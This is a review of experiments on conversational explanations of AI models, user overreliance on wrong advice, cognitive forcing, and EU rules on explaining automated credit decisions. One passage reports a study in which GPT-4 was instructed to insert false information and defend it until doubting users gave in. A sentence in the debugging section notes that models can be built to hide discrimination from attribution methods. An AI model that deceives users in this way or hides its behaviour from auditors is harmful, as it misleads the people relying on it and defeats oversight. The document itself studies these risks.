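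One group read the explanations in a report that listed every answer. The other picked questions from a list and saw the answers appear in a chat window. The questions covered which features mattered most and least for this person, how strong each feature's effect was, what would reverse the prediction, and what would keep it the same. Users could also ask what would happen if a single feature changed, and how its values were distributed in the data. Nobody could type a question in this menu-based dialogue, which is an advantage in an experiment because no question can be misinterpreted.

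The two groups did about equally well on the first test, but the menu group did better on the last one (U = 1002.99, p = 0.004). U comes from comparing each of the 54 report readers with each of the 53 menu users, which makes 2,862 pairs. Dividing U by 2,862 gives 0.35, the share of pairs in which the report reader scored higher. The menu user therefore scored higher in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

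The p-value fits a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still good evidence of a difference. The same calculation suggests that menu users probably also scored higher in about 54% of pairs on the first test, so the menu may have helped slightly less than the final scores suggest.

The way the researchers excluded participants is a bigger concern. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107. They removed some people for rushing or failing attention checks, but they also removed people for a mistake about the model. The researchers had added a feature called "Work Life Balance", filled it with random values, and made sure that the explanations always listed it as the least important. They excluded anyone who cited this feature as a reason in the final test.

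Such a person may have been careless, but may also have misread the explanations, which is what the experiment was meant to detect. Removing these people understates the menu's advantage if the report caused more of the misreadings, and exaggerates it if the menu did. The groups ended up almost the same size, which is reassuring, but only the number of people each group lost to this rule could show whether the exclusions biased the result.

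Although menu users learned more, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or how confident they were in their final predictions. A study that relied only on these ratings would have found no benefit from the menu. The groups also did not differ significantly on the altered cases during the learning phase, so the advantage appeared only after the explanations were removed.

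Mindlin and colleagues think the menu worked because deciding what to ask makes people process the answers more deeply. The report may also have been too much at once, since it gave every kind of answer for every case, and in that case a shorter report might have worked as well as the menu. People who click through questions may also spend longer on the answers than people who skim a page. The median participant took 26 minutes over the whole study, but this figure combines both groups, so it doesn't show whether they did.

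The researchers also compared the 15 menu users who improved most with 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more often what would happen if one feature changed, usually after finding out which features mattered most. Those who improved least often started with single features and stopped sooner. This doesn't prove that the questions caused the improvement, because keener participants probably ask more and learn more anyway. But the answers to such questions do provide information that the refused applicant could not work out from her attributions, namely the effect of a change. Both groups nonetheless rated this type of question the least useful on the list, so a bank that used customer ratings to decide which questions to drop might remove the type its customers most need.

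### A chat assistant against written guidance

Menu users could ask only the questions the researchers had thought of. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better when they can ask anything. Its 42 participants predicted a rental scheme's hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. They had help from a model that made the same predictions, but the researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data. This raised its average error from about 80 to about 130 rentals and taught it some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Participants who understood the model could therefore spot its mistakes and correct for them.

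The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings can be plotted separately for each feature. Both groups saw these plots. One group could also question an assistant, based on an OpenAI language model, that could run the prediction model through functions. The other group could open written answers to common questions about reading the plots. The researchers took these questions from earlier trials and from the topics they had designed the assistant to cover.

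All participants practised on 16 cases with feedback. The model was accurate on half of them and far off on the others. Participants then made predictions for new cases without feedback or help, and answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it went wrong.

| Result | Chat assistant | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of predictions (rentals) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (the model) |
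| Right answers about the model's behaviour (%) | 50 | 47 | 20 (guessing) |
| Right answers about where it goes wrong (%) | 34 | 31 | 17 (guessing) |

Across both groups, the participants had an average error of 99.31, lower than the model's 120.56, but none of the differences between the groups was significant.

Participants beat the model, but this doesn't show that either kind of assistance helped, because every group received one. They may have done well because they had seen feedback on 16 cases, knew that the model was imperfect, and could probably guess that few people cycle in strong wind. They also didn't need to understand the model very well to beat it, since they correctly answered about half the questions about its behaviour and only a third of those about its errors. In the terms of Buschmeier and colleagues, they were able to act with limited comprehension. Kruschel and colleagues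 themselves ask whether participants had understood anything or only picked up rules that worked for this task.

They also write that a much larger sample would probably not change the comparison between the groups, because the difference they observed was so small. That is too confident, since a difference observed in 42 people is a rough estimate. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the chat assistant's effect on error that runs from about 10 rentals lower to about 15 higher. Participants' error was only 21 rentals lower than the model's. The assistant could therefore have reduced their error by about half that amount, or increased it by most of that amount, without this experiment detecting either effect.

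Kruschel and colleagues present the results as preliminary and suggest several reasons for them. Participants spent 74 minutes on the study on average but made only modest use of the assistance. The task may have been too simple to raise many questions, or participants may have understood the model well enough from the plots. The last reason seems the most interesting, because a plot of how demand changes with temperature shows the effect of every possible change in temperature, which leaves less for a conversation to add. A SHAP bar doesn't show the effects of such changes, so the applicant had to ask for further runs of the model. The researchers plan a full study that includes an opaque model and a group with no assistance.

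### Finding answers with the system still open

Tests of complete dialogue systems often let people use the system while they answer questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' user study of SimXAI, 30 people explored a diabetes model with two versions of TalkToModel, one with its original parser and one with SimXAI in its place. The model and the explanation methods were the same in both. Each participant used both versions in random order and answered nine multiple-choice questions while using each. Participants had to find, for instance, the highest value of a feature in the data, the most important feature for a certain patient, or what the model would predict if one of the patient's values rose.

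With SimXAI, people got 92.1% of their answers right, compared with 59.0% for the original. These figures leave out questions that people said they couldn't answer. If those count as wrong, the results are 84.1% and 53.3%. People also needed fewer messages and less time with SimXAI, 5.8 minutes instead of 7.4.

Users of the original version rarely realised that something had gone wrong. They gave 100 wrong answers, compared with 19 with SimXAI, but with each version there were 24 times when users said they couldn't answer a question. TalkToModel's mistake with the glucose of 105 shows how this can happen. The system reported the wrong result in a normal, complete sentence, so a user who didn't check the conditions in the reply would have no reason to doubt it.

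TalkToModel's ratings depend heavily on what people compare it with. According to Mindlin and colleagues, participants in its original user study preferred it to a conventional dashboard. In the comparison with SimXAI, participants gave TalkToModel 3.13 out of 5 for keeping track of the conversation and 3.10 for helping them reach their goal, while SimXAI got 4.37 for both. Four fifths preferred SimXAI overall. TalkToModel was rated higher only for speed, and that difference was not significant.

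Nguyen and colleagues conclude that dialogue systems help users understand how a model behaves, but their data support only the narrower claim that people find correct answers more often when the system interprets their questions correctly. Someone could copy every answer from the screen and still be unable to predict the model's output for the next patient. Finding the right answer is enough for many purposes. A loan applicant may want to know only which debt to pay down to get approved, and she can ask again if she forgets. But the study can't show whether people learn more from a conversation than from a chart, because both sets of answers it compared came from conversations.

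Two very small studies of the Explainability Assistant compare chat with a dashboard that offers the same explanation methods. Krjutškov and colleagues had three energy specialists answer five questions with each interface. Together, the specialists got all 15 answers right in the chat and 14 of 15 on the dashboard. All three used the dashboard first, so they had already practised on similar questions before using the chat. They found the chat easy to use and gave it the highest rating for wanting to use it again, but some were more reserved about whether they trusted its outputs or understood how it worked.

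Barbu and colleagues varied the order when comparing the two interfaces for the heart-disease model. They recruited ten people with backgrounds in healthcare and kept the data from five. All five found a patient's correct prediction with both interfaces, and all could say what would happen if one feature changed.

Participants did better with the chat than with the dashboard when asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction. In the chat, four of the five correctly named the patient's resting blood pressure. On the dashboard, all five named the feature that matters most across all patients, although two pointed out that the question could be about either the one patient or all patients. The dashboard showed the two rankings in neighbouring panels, whereas the chat gave the answer for the patient the user had named.

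This mistake could lead a doctor to tell a patient that the wrong thing explained her risk. Clearer labels on the dashboard might prevent it, but users would still have to know that there are two rankings and choose between them, while someone who types a question about patient 39 has already made that choice. The dashboard has an advantage for people who don't yet know what to ask, because it shows them everything at once. The three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the dashboard with dialogue.

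### Why the results differ

The experiments look contradictory until one compares what each group received and when the researchers took the help away.

| Study | Conversation compared with | Same content for both groups | Same time for both groups | Help gone during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | rereading | no | yes, on average | yes |
| *Conversational Explanations* | rereading, or a weaker chatbot | no | yes, on average | yes |
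| Mindlin and colleagues | a full report | yes | not controlled | yes |
| Kruschel and colleagues | written answers | mostly | not controlled | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | another chat system | yes | not controlled | no |
| Krjutškov and colleagues | a dashboard | yes | not controlled | no |
| Barbu and colleagues | a dashboard | yes | not controlled | no |

Conversation had a clear advantage over rereading when it also brought new information. The experts explained what the pictures meant to people who had never seen such pictures, and the test covered this general knowledge. In the bicycle experiment, both groups could read an explanation of the plots, and the questions were about details of particular curves that people could see for themselves, so an assistant had much less to contribute.

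The assistant also makes a difference only if people use it. The conversations with experts averaged 27 turns, and participants had nothing else to do for those 15 minutes. In the bicycle experiment, the chat was optional and available alongside the task. A bank's assistant would be more like the one in the bicycle experiment, and many applicants would probably never open the chat window.

The results of Mindlin and colleagues and of Kruschel and colleagues seem to conflict most, but they may be compatible. In the first experiment a menu of questions did better than a report, while in the second written answers did as well as a chatbot. The menu and the written answers were much alike, since in both cases people opened prepared answers to prepared questions. Both results would make sense if choosing one's questions helps more than getting every answer at once, and typing them freely adds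 little. The similarity isn't complete, because the menu's answers concerned one person's predicted income, while the written guidance explained how to read plots in general. To be sure, someone would have to test a report, a menu and a free-form chat with the same model.

If this interpretation is right, a bank could benefit from using a menu, which is cheaper than a chatbot and avoids the risk of misread questions. But a menu is unlikely to include "Why isn't it worth paying off my debt, if I'd only get to 0.475?", and the applicant wouldn't look for that question because she doesn't know her calculation is wrong. None of the tests measured how often people were left with a specific false belief like this, so they may underestimate how much free-form conversation can help the few people who need it most.

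Kruschel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju for the concern that talking with a fluent language model makes people think they understand more than they do. The experiments here that both tested users and asked them to rate their own understanding show little sign of this. People who talked to the experts improved on both measures, and menu users improved on the test without rating their understanding any higher. But a language model did not write the explanations in either case.

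### Did any of them adapt to the user?

None of these experiments tested whether it helps to adapt an explanation to what the user has understood. The menu gave everyone the same answer to the same question. TalkToModel and SimXAI use earlier messages to work out what a question refers to, but they don't estimate what the user knows. EMCEE answers whatever users ask but leaves them to find the gaps in their own understanding.

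The human experts in the first experiment are the exception. They were trying to help each person understand gradually, and they could tell from a confused question that an earlier answer had failed. This may well have been co-construction, and it may be why the conversations worked. But because the other group had no conversation, we can't tell whether the benefit came from the adaptation, the extra information, or being able to ask questions.

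To measure the effect of adapting explanations to the user's understanding, researchers have to give both groups a dialogue and adapt the explanations in only one. The experiments on Quarto did this, as did Fichtel and colleagues, who instructed a language model to monitor the user's understanding and provide scaffolding. The results were mixed, and none of the explanations concerned an AI decision.

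Adding a third group to the study by Zhang and colleagues would be simple and would help answer the question. Each participant in this group would read the transcript of someone else's conversation with the expert. They would get the same information as that person and could spend the same time on it, but the answers would address another person's confusions. If they then predicted the model's output just as well, a bank could publish a few good conversations instead of paying for new ones.

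## Whether users follow wrong advice more often

A loan officer who receives the output of a bank's model as advice can overrule it, whereas an applicant cannot, even if he understands the model. An explanation should help the officer tell good advice from bad. Understanding the model is not enough for this, because the officer may know exactly how it arrived at a refusal without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

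*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions of this kind. It distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An officer relies on advice when he adopts it, which he may have to do even if he distrusts the program. Overreliance means adopting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires recognising which advice is correct and acting accordingly.

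People's ratings of how much they would rely on an AI system predict only moderately well how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings explained about 18% of the variation. Researchers who want to measure overreliance therefore have to observe what people do when the advice is wrong.

### How researchers count overreliance

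Suppose an officer decides on ten applications twice, once before and once after seeing the model's advice. He can only approve or refuse, and the advice is right in seven of the ten cases.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 4 |
| wrong | right | right | 2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 1 |
| right | wrong | right | 1 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
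| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |

The next table gives his results on the usual measures, alongside those of two colleagues who make the same first decisions. One then always adopts the advice, and the other never changes his mind.

| Measure | What it counts | This officer (%) | Always follows (%) | Never changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final decisions, out of 10 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
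| Agreement | final decisions that match the advice, out of 10 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Switching | changes to match the advice, out of 5 disagreements | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Overreliance | wrong advice followed, out of 3 | 67 | 100 | 33 |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected, out of 7 | 14 | 0 | 43 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first decisions corrected after right advice, out of 3 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
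| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first decisions kept despite wrong advice, out of 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the officer who weighs the advice from the one who accepts all of it. The simple overreliance measure is also flawed, because the officer who ignored all the advice still scores 33% after happening to make the same mistake as the model once.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR in 2023 to avoid this. The two measures count only cases in which either the officer's first decision or the advice was right, but not both. An explanation that helps him tell right advice from wrong should raise at least one measure without lowering the other. If it only makes him follow advice more often, RAIR rises and RSR falls. The drawback is that few cases qualify. This officer's RSR depends on two decisions, and if he had got both wrong at first, he would have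 no RSR.

### Dashboard, scripted chat and language model

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 online participants to each judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven features such as income and loan amount. Participants then saw a model's recommendation and could change their decision. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot without advice, people had been right about 60% of the time.

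One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also consult five explanation methods: SHAP, counterfactuals, what-if runs, curves showing how one feature affects predictions in general, and the path through a decision tree. The dashboard had a tab for each method. A scripted, menu-based chat offered the same methods as questions to click. A second scripted chat also steered users towards the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision. In the last version, GPT-4 agents interpreted typed questions, ran the explanation methods and described the results in prose.

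| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Accuracy (%) | 62 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| Agreement (%) | 74 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 89 |
| Right advice followed (%) | 76 | 86 | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| Wrong advice followed (%) | 70 | 85 | 87 | 85 | 93 |
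| RAIR (%) | 35 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| RSR (%) | 57 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 11 |

The two rows on advice followed can be calculated from accuracy and agreement. With only two possible answers, a final decision is right if it agrees with right advice or disagrees with wrong advice. Since the advice was wrong in three cases out of ten,

$$\text{wrong advice followed}=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{accuracy}+0.3}{0.6}$$

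For the invented officer, this gives (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3)/0.6, or 67%, which is correct. The published averages are rounded, so the results for the experiment may be off by a percentage point or two.

People followed wrong advice more often when they had explanations. Of the three wrong recommendations, the average participant accepted 2.1 without an explanation, about 2.6 with the dashboard or either scripted chat, and 2.8 with the language model. Participants with explanations also accepted more of the right recommendations, so accuracy hardly changed and did not differ significantly between groups. Every group was less accurate than the 70% it would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

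Most of the increase in overreliance came from having explanations at all. RSR differed by 0.62 standard deviations between no explanation and the dashboard, but by only 0.14 between the dashboard and the scripted chat. Menu-based conversation therefore made little difference to overreliance. It may have helped people accept correct advice, since only the scripted chat had a significantly higher RAIR than no explanation. But the overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, above the 0.0125 threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

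He and colleagues also conclude that language-model agents increased overreliance. RSR was significantly lower with the language model than with the dashboard, by about half a standard deviation. But only the comparison with the scripted chat isolates the language model's effect, and that difference was not significant. The researchers also added the language-model group in a follow-up that their preregistration did not cover. The result is a good reason for concern about fluent assistants, but it needs to be replicated.

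The RSR averages look too low. Participants without explanations switched to the advice in 31% of all disagreements, but according to the RAIR and RSR figures, they switched 35% of the time when the advice was right and 43% when it was wrong. The overall rate would normally lie between those two. One possible cause is that participants who never had a right decision to defend got an RSR of zero. The calculated shares of wrong advice followed do not have this problem, and they are also highest for the language model.

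### Better understanding and higher trust?

He and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but in their introduction they describe "limited improvements". The introduction is closer to their results, but it still overstates the improvements.

People who used the scripted chats did not rate their understanding significantly higher than people who used the dashboard. On one measure of trust, participants with these three interfaces found the system more understandable and predictable than those without explanations. The chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard on this measure, and two other measures of trust showed no effect. The researchers consider their trust hypothesis partly supported because the chats' averages were marginally higher. They found no support for their hypotheses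 that chat would improve understanding and appropriate reliance, or that steering the chat would help further.

The language-model group scored significantly lower than the others on what the researchers call objective feature understanding, which compares the three features a participant gave as reasons for their own decision with the features SHAP ranked highest. This is a questionable measure of understanding because someone who knew which features drove the model's advice, but disagreed with that reasoning, would score badly. Disagreement is unlikely to explain this group's result, though, because participants in it agreed with the advice 89% of the time. They seem to have accepted the advice without adopting the reasons behind it.

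Experiments with static explanations have found a milder version of the same pattern. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected how often people gave up a wrong answer for right advice (RAIR), but had no significant effect on how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Participants did not override wrong advice significantly more or less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), so the overall improvement came from accepting right advice more often.

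### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the overreliance comes from an illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People with this illusion believe they understand something more deeply than they do. An officer who has clicked through five explanations may feel that he has examined the recommendation thoroughly, although he has only learned how the model produced it.

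The idea is plausible, but the study does not test it. To do so, researchers could ask participants how well they understand the model, have them predict its decisions on new cases, and compare their ratings with their accuracy. They would then have to show that people who overestimate their understanding accept wrong advice more often.

He and colleagues instead infer the illusion from correlations. Participants who thought the explanations had improved their grasp of the important features tended to have a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29), but so did participants with better objective feature understanding (−0.30). If an illusion were to blame, one would expect real understanding to protect people, or at least to do less harm. The objective measure is too weak to settle this, but the result doesn't support the theory.

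A general tendency to trust automation could also produce the first correlation, because participants with a stronger tendency rated their understanding higher and were less likely to keep a correct decision. If fluent conversation had strengthened an illusion, the language-model group should have trusted the system most. But its trust ratings were somewhat, though not significantly, lower than those of the other groups with explanations.

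There are simpler explanations for this group's results. The researchers paid participants £4 for an estimated 30 minutes, but those with the language model took 62 minutes on average. By the eighth applicant, some may have wanted to finish. Others asked the assistant for its own opinion and may have treated the reply as an independent second judgement, although the assistant was built to explain the AI's decision.

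The explanations may also have given people little they could check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. A solved maze is easy to check by following the line to the exit. A SHAP chart for a refused applicant may show that debt and income weighed most, but they would probably also weigh most in a correct refusal. The chart helps the officer catch an error only if he notices something wrong in it, such as an income figure that leaves out the applicant's second job. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also reports that feature-importance explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance.

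### Follow-up questions to a chatbot that is wrong

An officer who doubts a recommendation can ask about it in a dialogue. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed 77 people working with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to include false information in its answers and defend it with plausible reasons. Participants ranked objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. None of these tasks involved explaining an AI decision.

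They recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and used software to group similar stretches of behaviour. They then looked for groups whose members had let many or few of the errors into their work. In the survival task, nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. Their messages included doubts such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot answered these doubts, and the participants adopted its ranking. One participant reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and said "it convinced me".

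These people noticed that something might be wrong, so they didn't accept the advice blindly. Their mistake was to put the question to the same system that had given the wrong advice. Liu and colleagues describe this as monitoring one's own thinking without acting on the result.

This pattern appeared in only one of the three tasks, and it is a correlation. The experiment also encouraged reliance. The chatbot was instructed not to back down, whereas an ordinary one might have corrected itself. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers warned them they might lose part of their pay if they did not work with the chatbot and take the task seriously.

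The loan officer faces a related problem even if the assistant never invents anything. Suppose the model underrates applicants with two jobs. He asks why it refused one of them and gets a correct attribution, then asks what would reverse the refusal and gets a valid counterfactual. Both answers are true of the model, but neither shows him that the model is wrong about this applicant. To find that out, he needs other information, such as the applicant's payslips or the repayment records of similar customers.

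In two of the tasks, people who relied less on the chatbot first spent time reading the instructions. In the survival task, they tended to read the chatbot's answer and then rank the objects themselves, whereas heavy users went back to it for one object after another. Several of the people who relied less on it said they had formed their own idea before consulting it.

### Deciding first and cognitive forcing

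An obvious remedy is to make the officer record his own decision before he sees the advice. He then has a view to defend and can notice when the advice differs from it. But he has to work through every case, including those where the advice would have saved him the trouble.

But participants in every group of the experiment by He and colleagues made their own decision first and still accepted most of the wrong recommendations. A first decision is therefore not enough. The experiment doesn't show how much it helps, because there was no group without it. The same applies to most of this research, since 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis use such a two-step procedure, which researchers need to calculate RAIR and RSR. When the recommendation is already on the screen as the officer opens the file, overreliance could well be worse than these experiments suggest.

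Asking users to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is one form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept a system's output. Other forms delay the recommendation or make people answer a question about it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes the best-known test, published by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021. Three kinds of forcing slightly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but they did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

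Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people defer to the AI even more, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

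The kind of question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

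The exercise on assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing the mental effort people reported, but participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. Combining the two seemed to bring no benefit and may have done harm. Users' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them, as in the menu experiment by Mindlin and colleagues.

A dialogue system could put such a question to the loan officer. If it asked him which assumptions about the applicant's income the recommendation depends on, he might think of the second job. This extrapolates from writing tasks, and Ghosh and colleagues tested questions placed before a finished draft, not within a conversation. *AI Watchdog* reports that, to its researchers' knowledge, no one had tried cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer AI conversations.

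### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks that cognitive forcing only delays the system's advice and leaves the basic problem in place, because the system still recommends one answer and explains only that answer. He compares such a system to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, without recommending an answer.

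He calls the alternative evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The program highlights three as likely but does not choose between them. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. The doctor can then ask for the same information about another diagnosis. Because the program makes no recommendation, the doctor also has less to fixate on.

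Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence probably takes more effort. The evidence also comes from a model, so if a loan model undervalues second jobs, its list of points in an applicant's favour will undervalue them too.

The first experiments had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people given evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people given either recommendations or only explanations. Their underreliance was slightly higher than the recommendation group's. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants made little use of the evidence, so they may have decided much as they would have with an ordinary system.

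The steered chat built by He and colleagues was an attempt to apply Miller's idea to dialogue. It showed how the user's own three reasons figured in the model's prediction. Its users followed 85% of the wrong recommendations, the same share as dashboard users. But they also saw the model's recommendation, which Miller wants to remove. Discussing the user's own reasons therefore did little to stop users from following wrong advice when the recommendation was on the screen, and the experiment didn't test the chat without one.

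Withholding the recommendation can make decisions less accurate when the model is better than the person. The people in the pilot were right about 60% of the time on their own, and the model 70%, so if a bank hid its model's recommendations from such people, the evidence it showed them would have to raise their accuracy by about 10 percentage points to match the model. Miller proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where someone has time to explore the options, and accepts that recommendations may work better for large numbers of decisions. A bank might therefore keep recommendations for routine applications and give its officers evidence for both sides in difficult ones, provided it can tell in advance which applications are difficult.

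## Which explanation suits debugging, auditing and contesting a decision

A loan officer uses an explanation of a model to assess one application. A developer needs one to debug the model, an auditor to audit it, and a refused applicant to contest the decision. An explanation that suits one of them may be nearly useless to another.

A developer looks for faults that often show only across many cases. If the model scores people with two jobs too low, one wrong refusal looks much like any other, but attributions for 10,000 refusals may show that a second job nearly always lowers the score. LIME needed three seconds to explain one prediction on a laptop, so computing these attributions would take about eight hours, whereas a developer could not hold a conversation about each refusal.

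The attributions also have to be repeatable, or the developer can't tell whether a change in them comes from a change in the model. With many features, software estimates SHAP values from a random sample of orders. In the loan example, each order gives debt either −0.10 or −0.25, so an average over 100 sampled orders would typically be off by about 0.0075. Because debt and income actually tie, an error that small can put either one first, and two runs would disagree about the top factor roughly half the time. Storing the seed, the number that determines the random sample, prevents this. Dialogue can still help a developer who doesn't know where to look, since TalkToModel turns a typed question into a query over many cases, which the developer can save and run again after every change.

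An auditor has to convince people who don't trust the bank and took no part in the conversation. Those people need a record that lets them repeat the calculation: the application, the model version, the baseline, the method with its settings, and the result. A free-form chat is a poor record because its content depends on what the auditor happened to ask. Attributions supplied by the bank aren't enough either, since a dishonest developer can build a model whose discrimination LIME and SHAP don't detect. The auditor should also compare the model's decisions on real past applications, because such a model still discriminates there.

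A professional such as the loan officer needs to check a case quickly. He should see the entries the model used and the main factors in the same place every time, so that he notices if a second job is missing. A chat makes more sense for unusual cases, since using one for every case would take too long. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people took nearly twice as long with a language-model chat as with a dashboard.

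The refused applicant may want to object to the decision or to get a different result next time, and she needs different information for each. To object, she needs a fact that makes the decision wrong or unlawful, such as an outdated debt figure or a factor the bank must not use. To get a different result, she needs to know which changes would be enough. A counterfactual search can find those changes but may leave out the facts she needs to object. If the search is limited to changes she could make, it will exclude her age, however heavily age is weighted in the model. An attribution chart could show the influence of her age, but not how much debt she would have to repay.

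### The right to information under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

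She can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Articles 13 and 14 therefore require the bank to tell her, without being asked, that it decides automatically, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets her request the same information. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.

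Companies often buy scores from credit agencies. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the scoring itself can count as an automated decision, even if the agency only calculates the score and leaves the final decision to the company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this applies if the company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract.

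### The phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

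An Austrian court held in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. The firm sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna still declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to a second court, which asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. He also wanted the firm to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

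The Court of Justice chose a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the firm's system is no excuse. CK must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result.

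The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable assessment that the phone company used, and why this differed from the result it gave CK. If a chatbot refused a loan and then composed a plausible reason, its operator would have a similar duty to explain how the chatbot actually reached the decision.

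A firm may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice then requires the firm to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule. The comparison scores that the expert wanted would therefore go to an authority or a judge first. This arrangement fits the different needs of applicants and auditors because CK gets a short explanation she can follow, while someone with the power to check it sees the details.

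These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation in summer 2026. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

The GDPR's right to an explanation gives the applicant a weaker claim when a loan officer really weighs the model's advice, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is also meant for such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the consolidated text on its website, it covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, takes on the basis of the output of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.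 The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives her this right.

On paper, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act became applicable. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. They did so in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which neither changes nor postpones Article 86, in Chapter IX. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that 2 August 2026 still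 applies to provisions without a date of their own.

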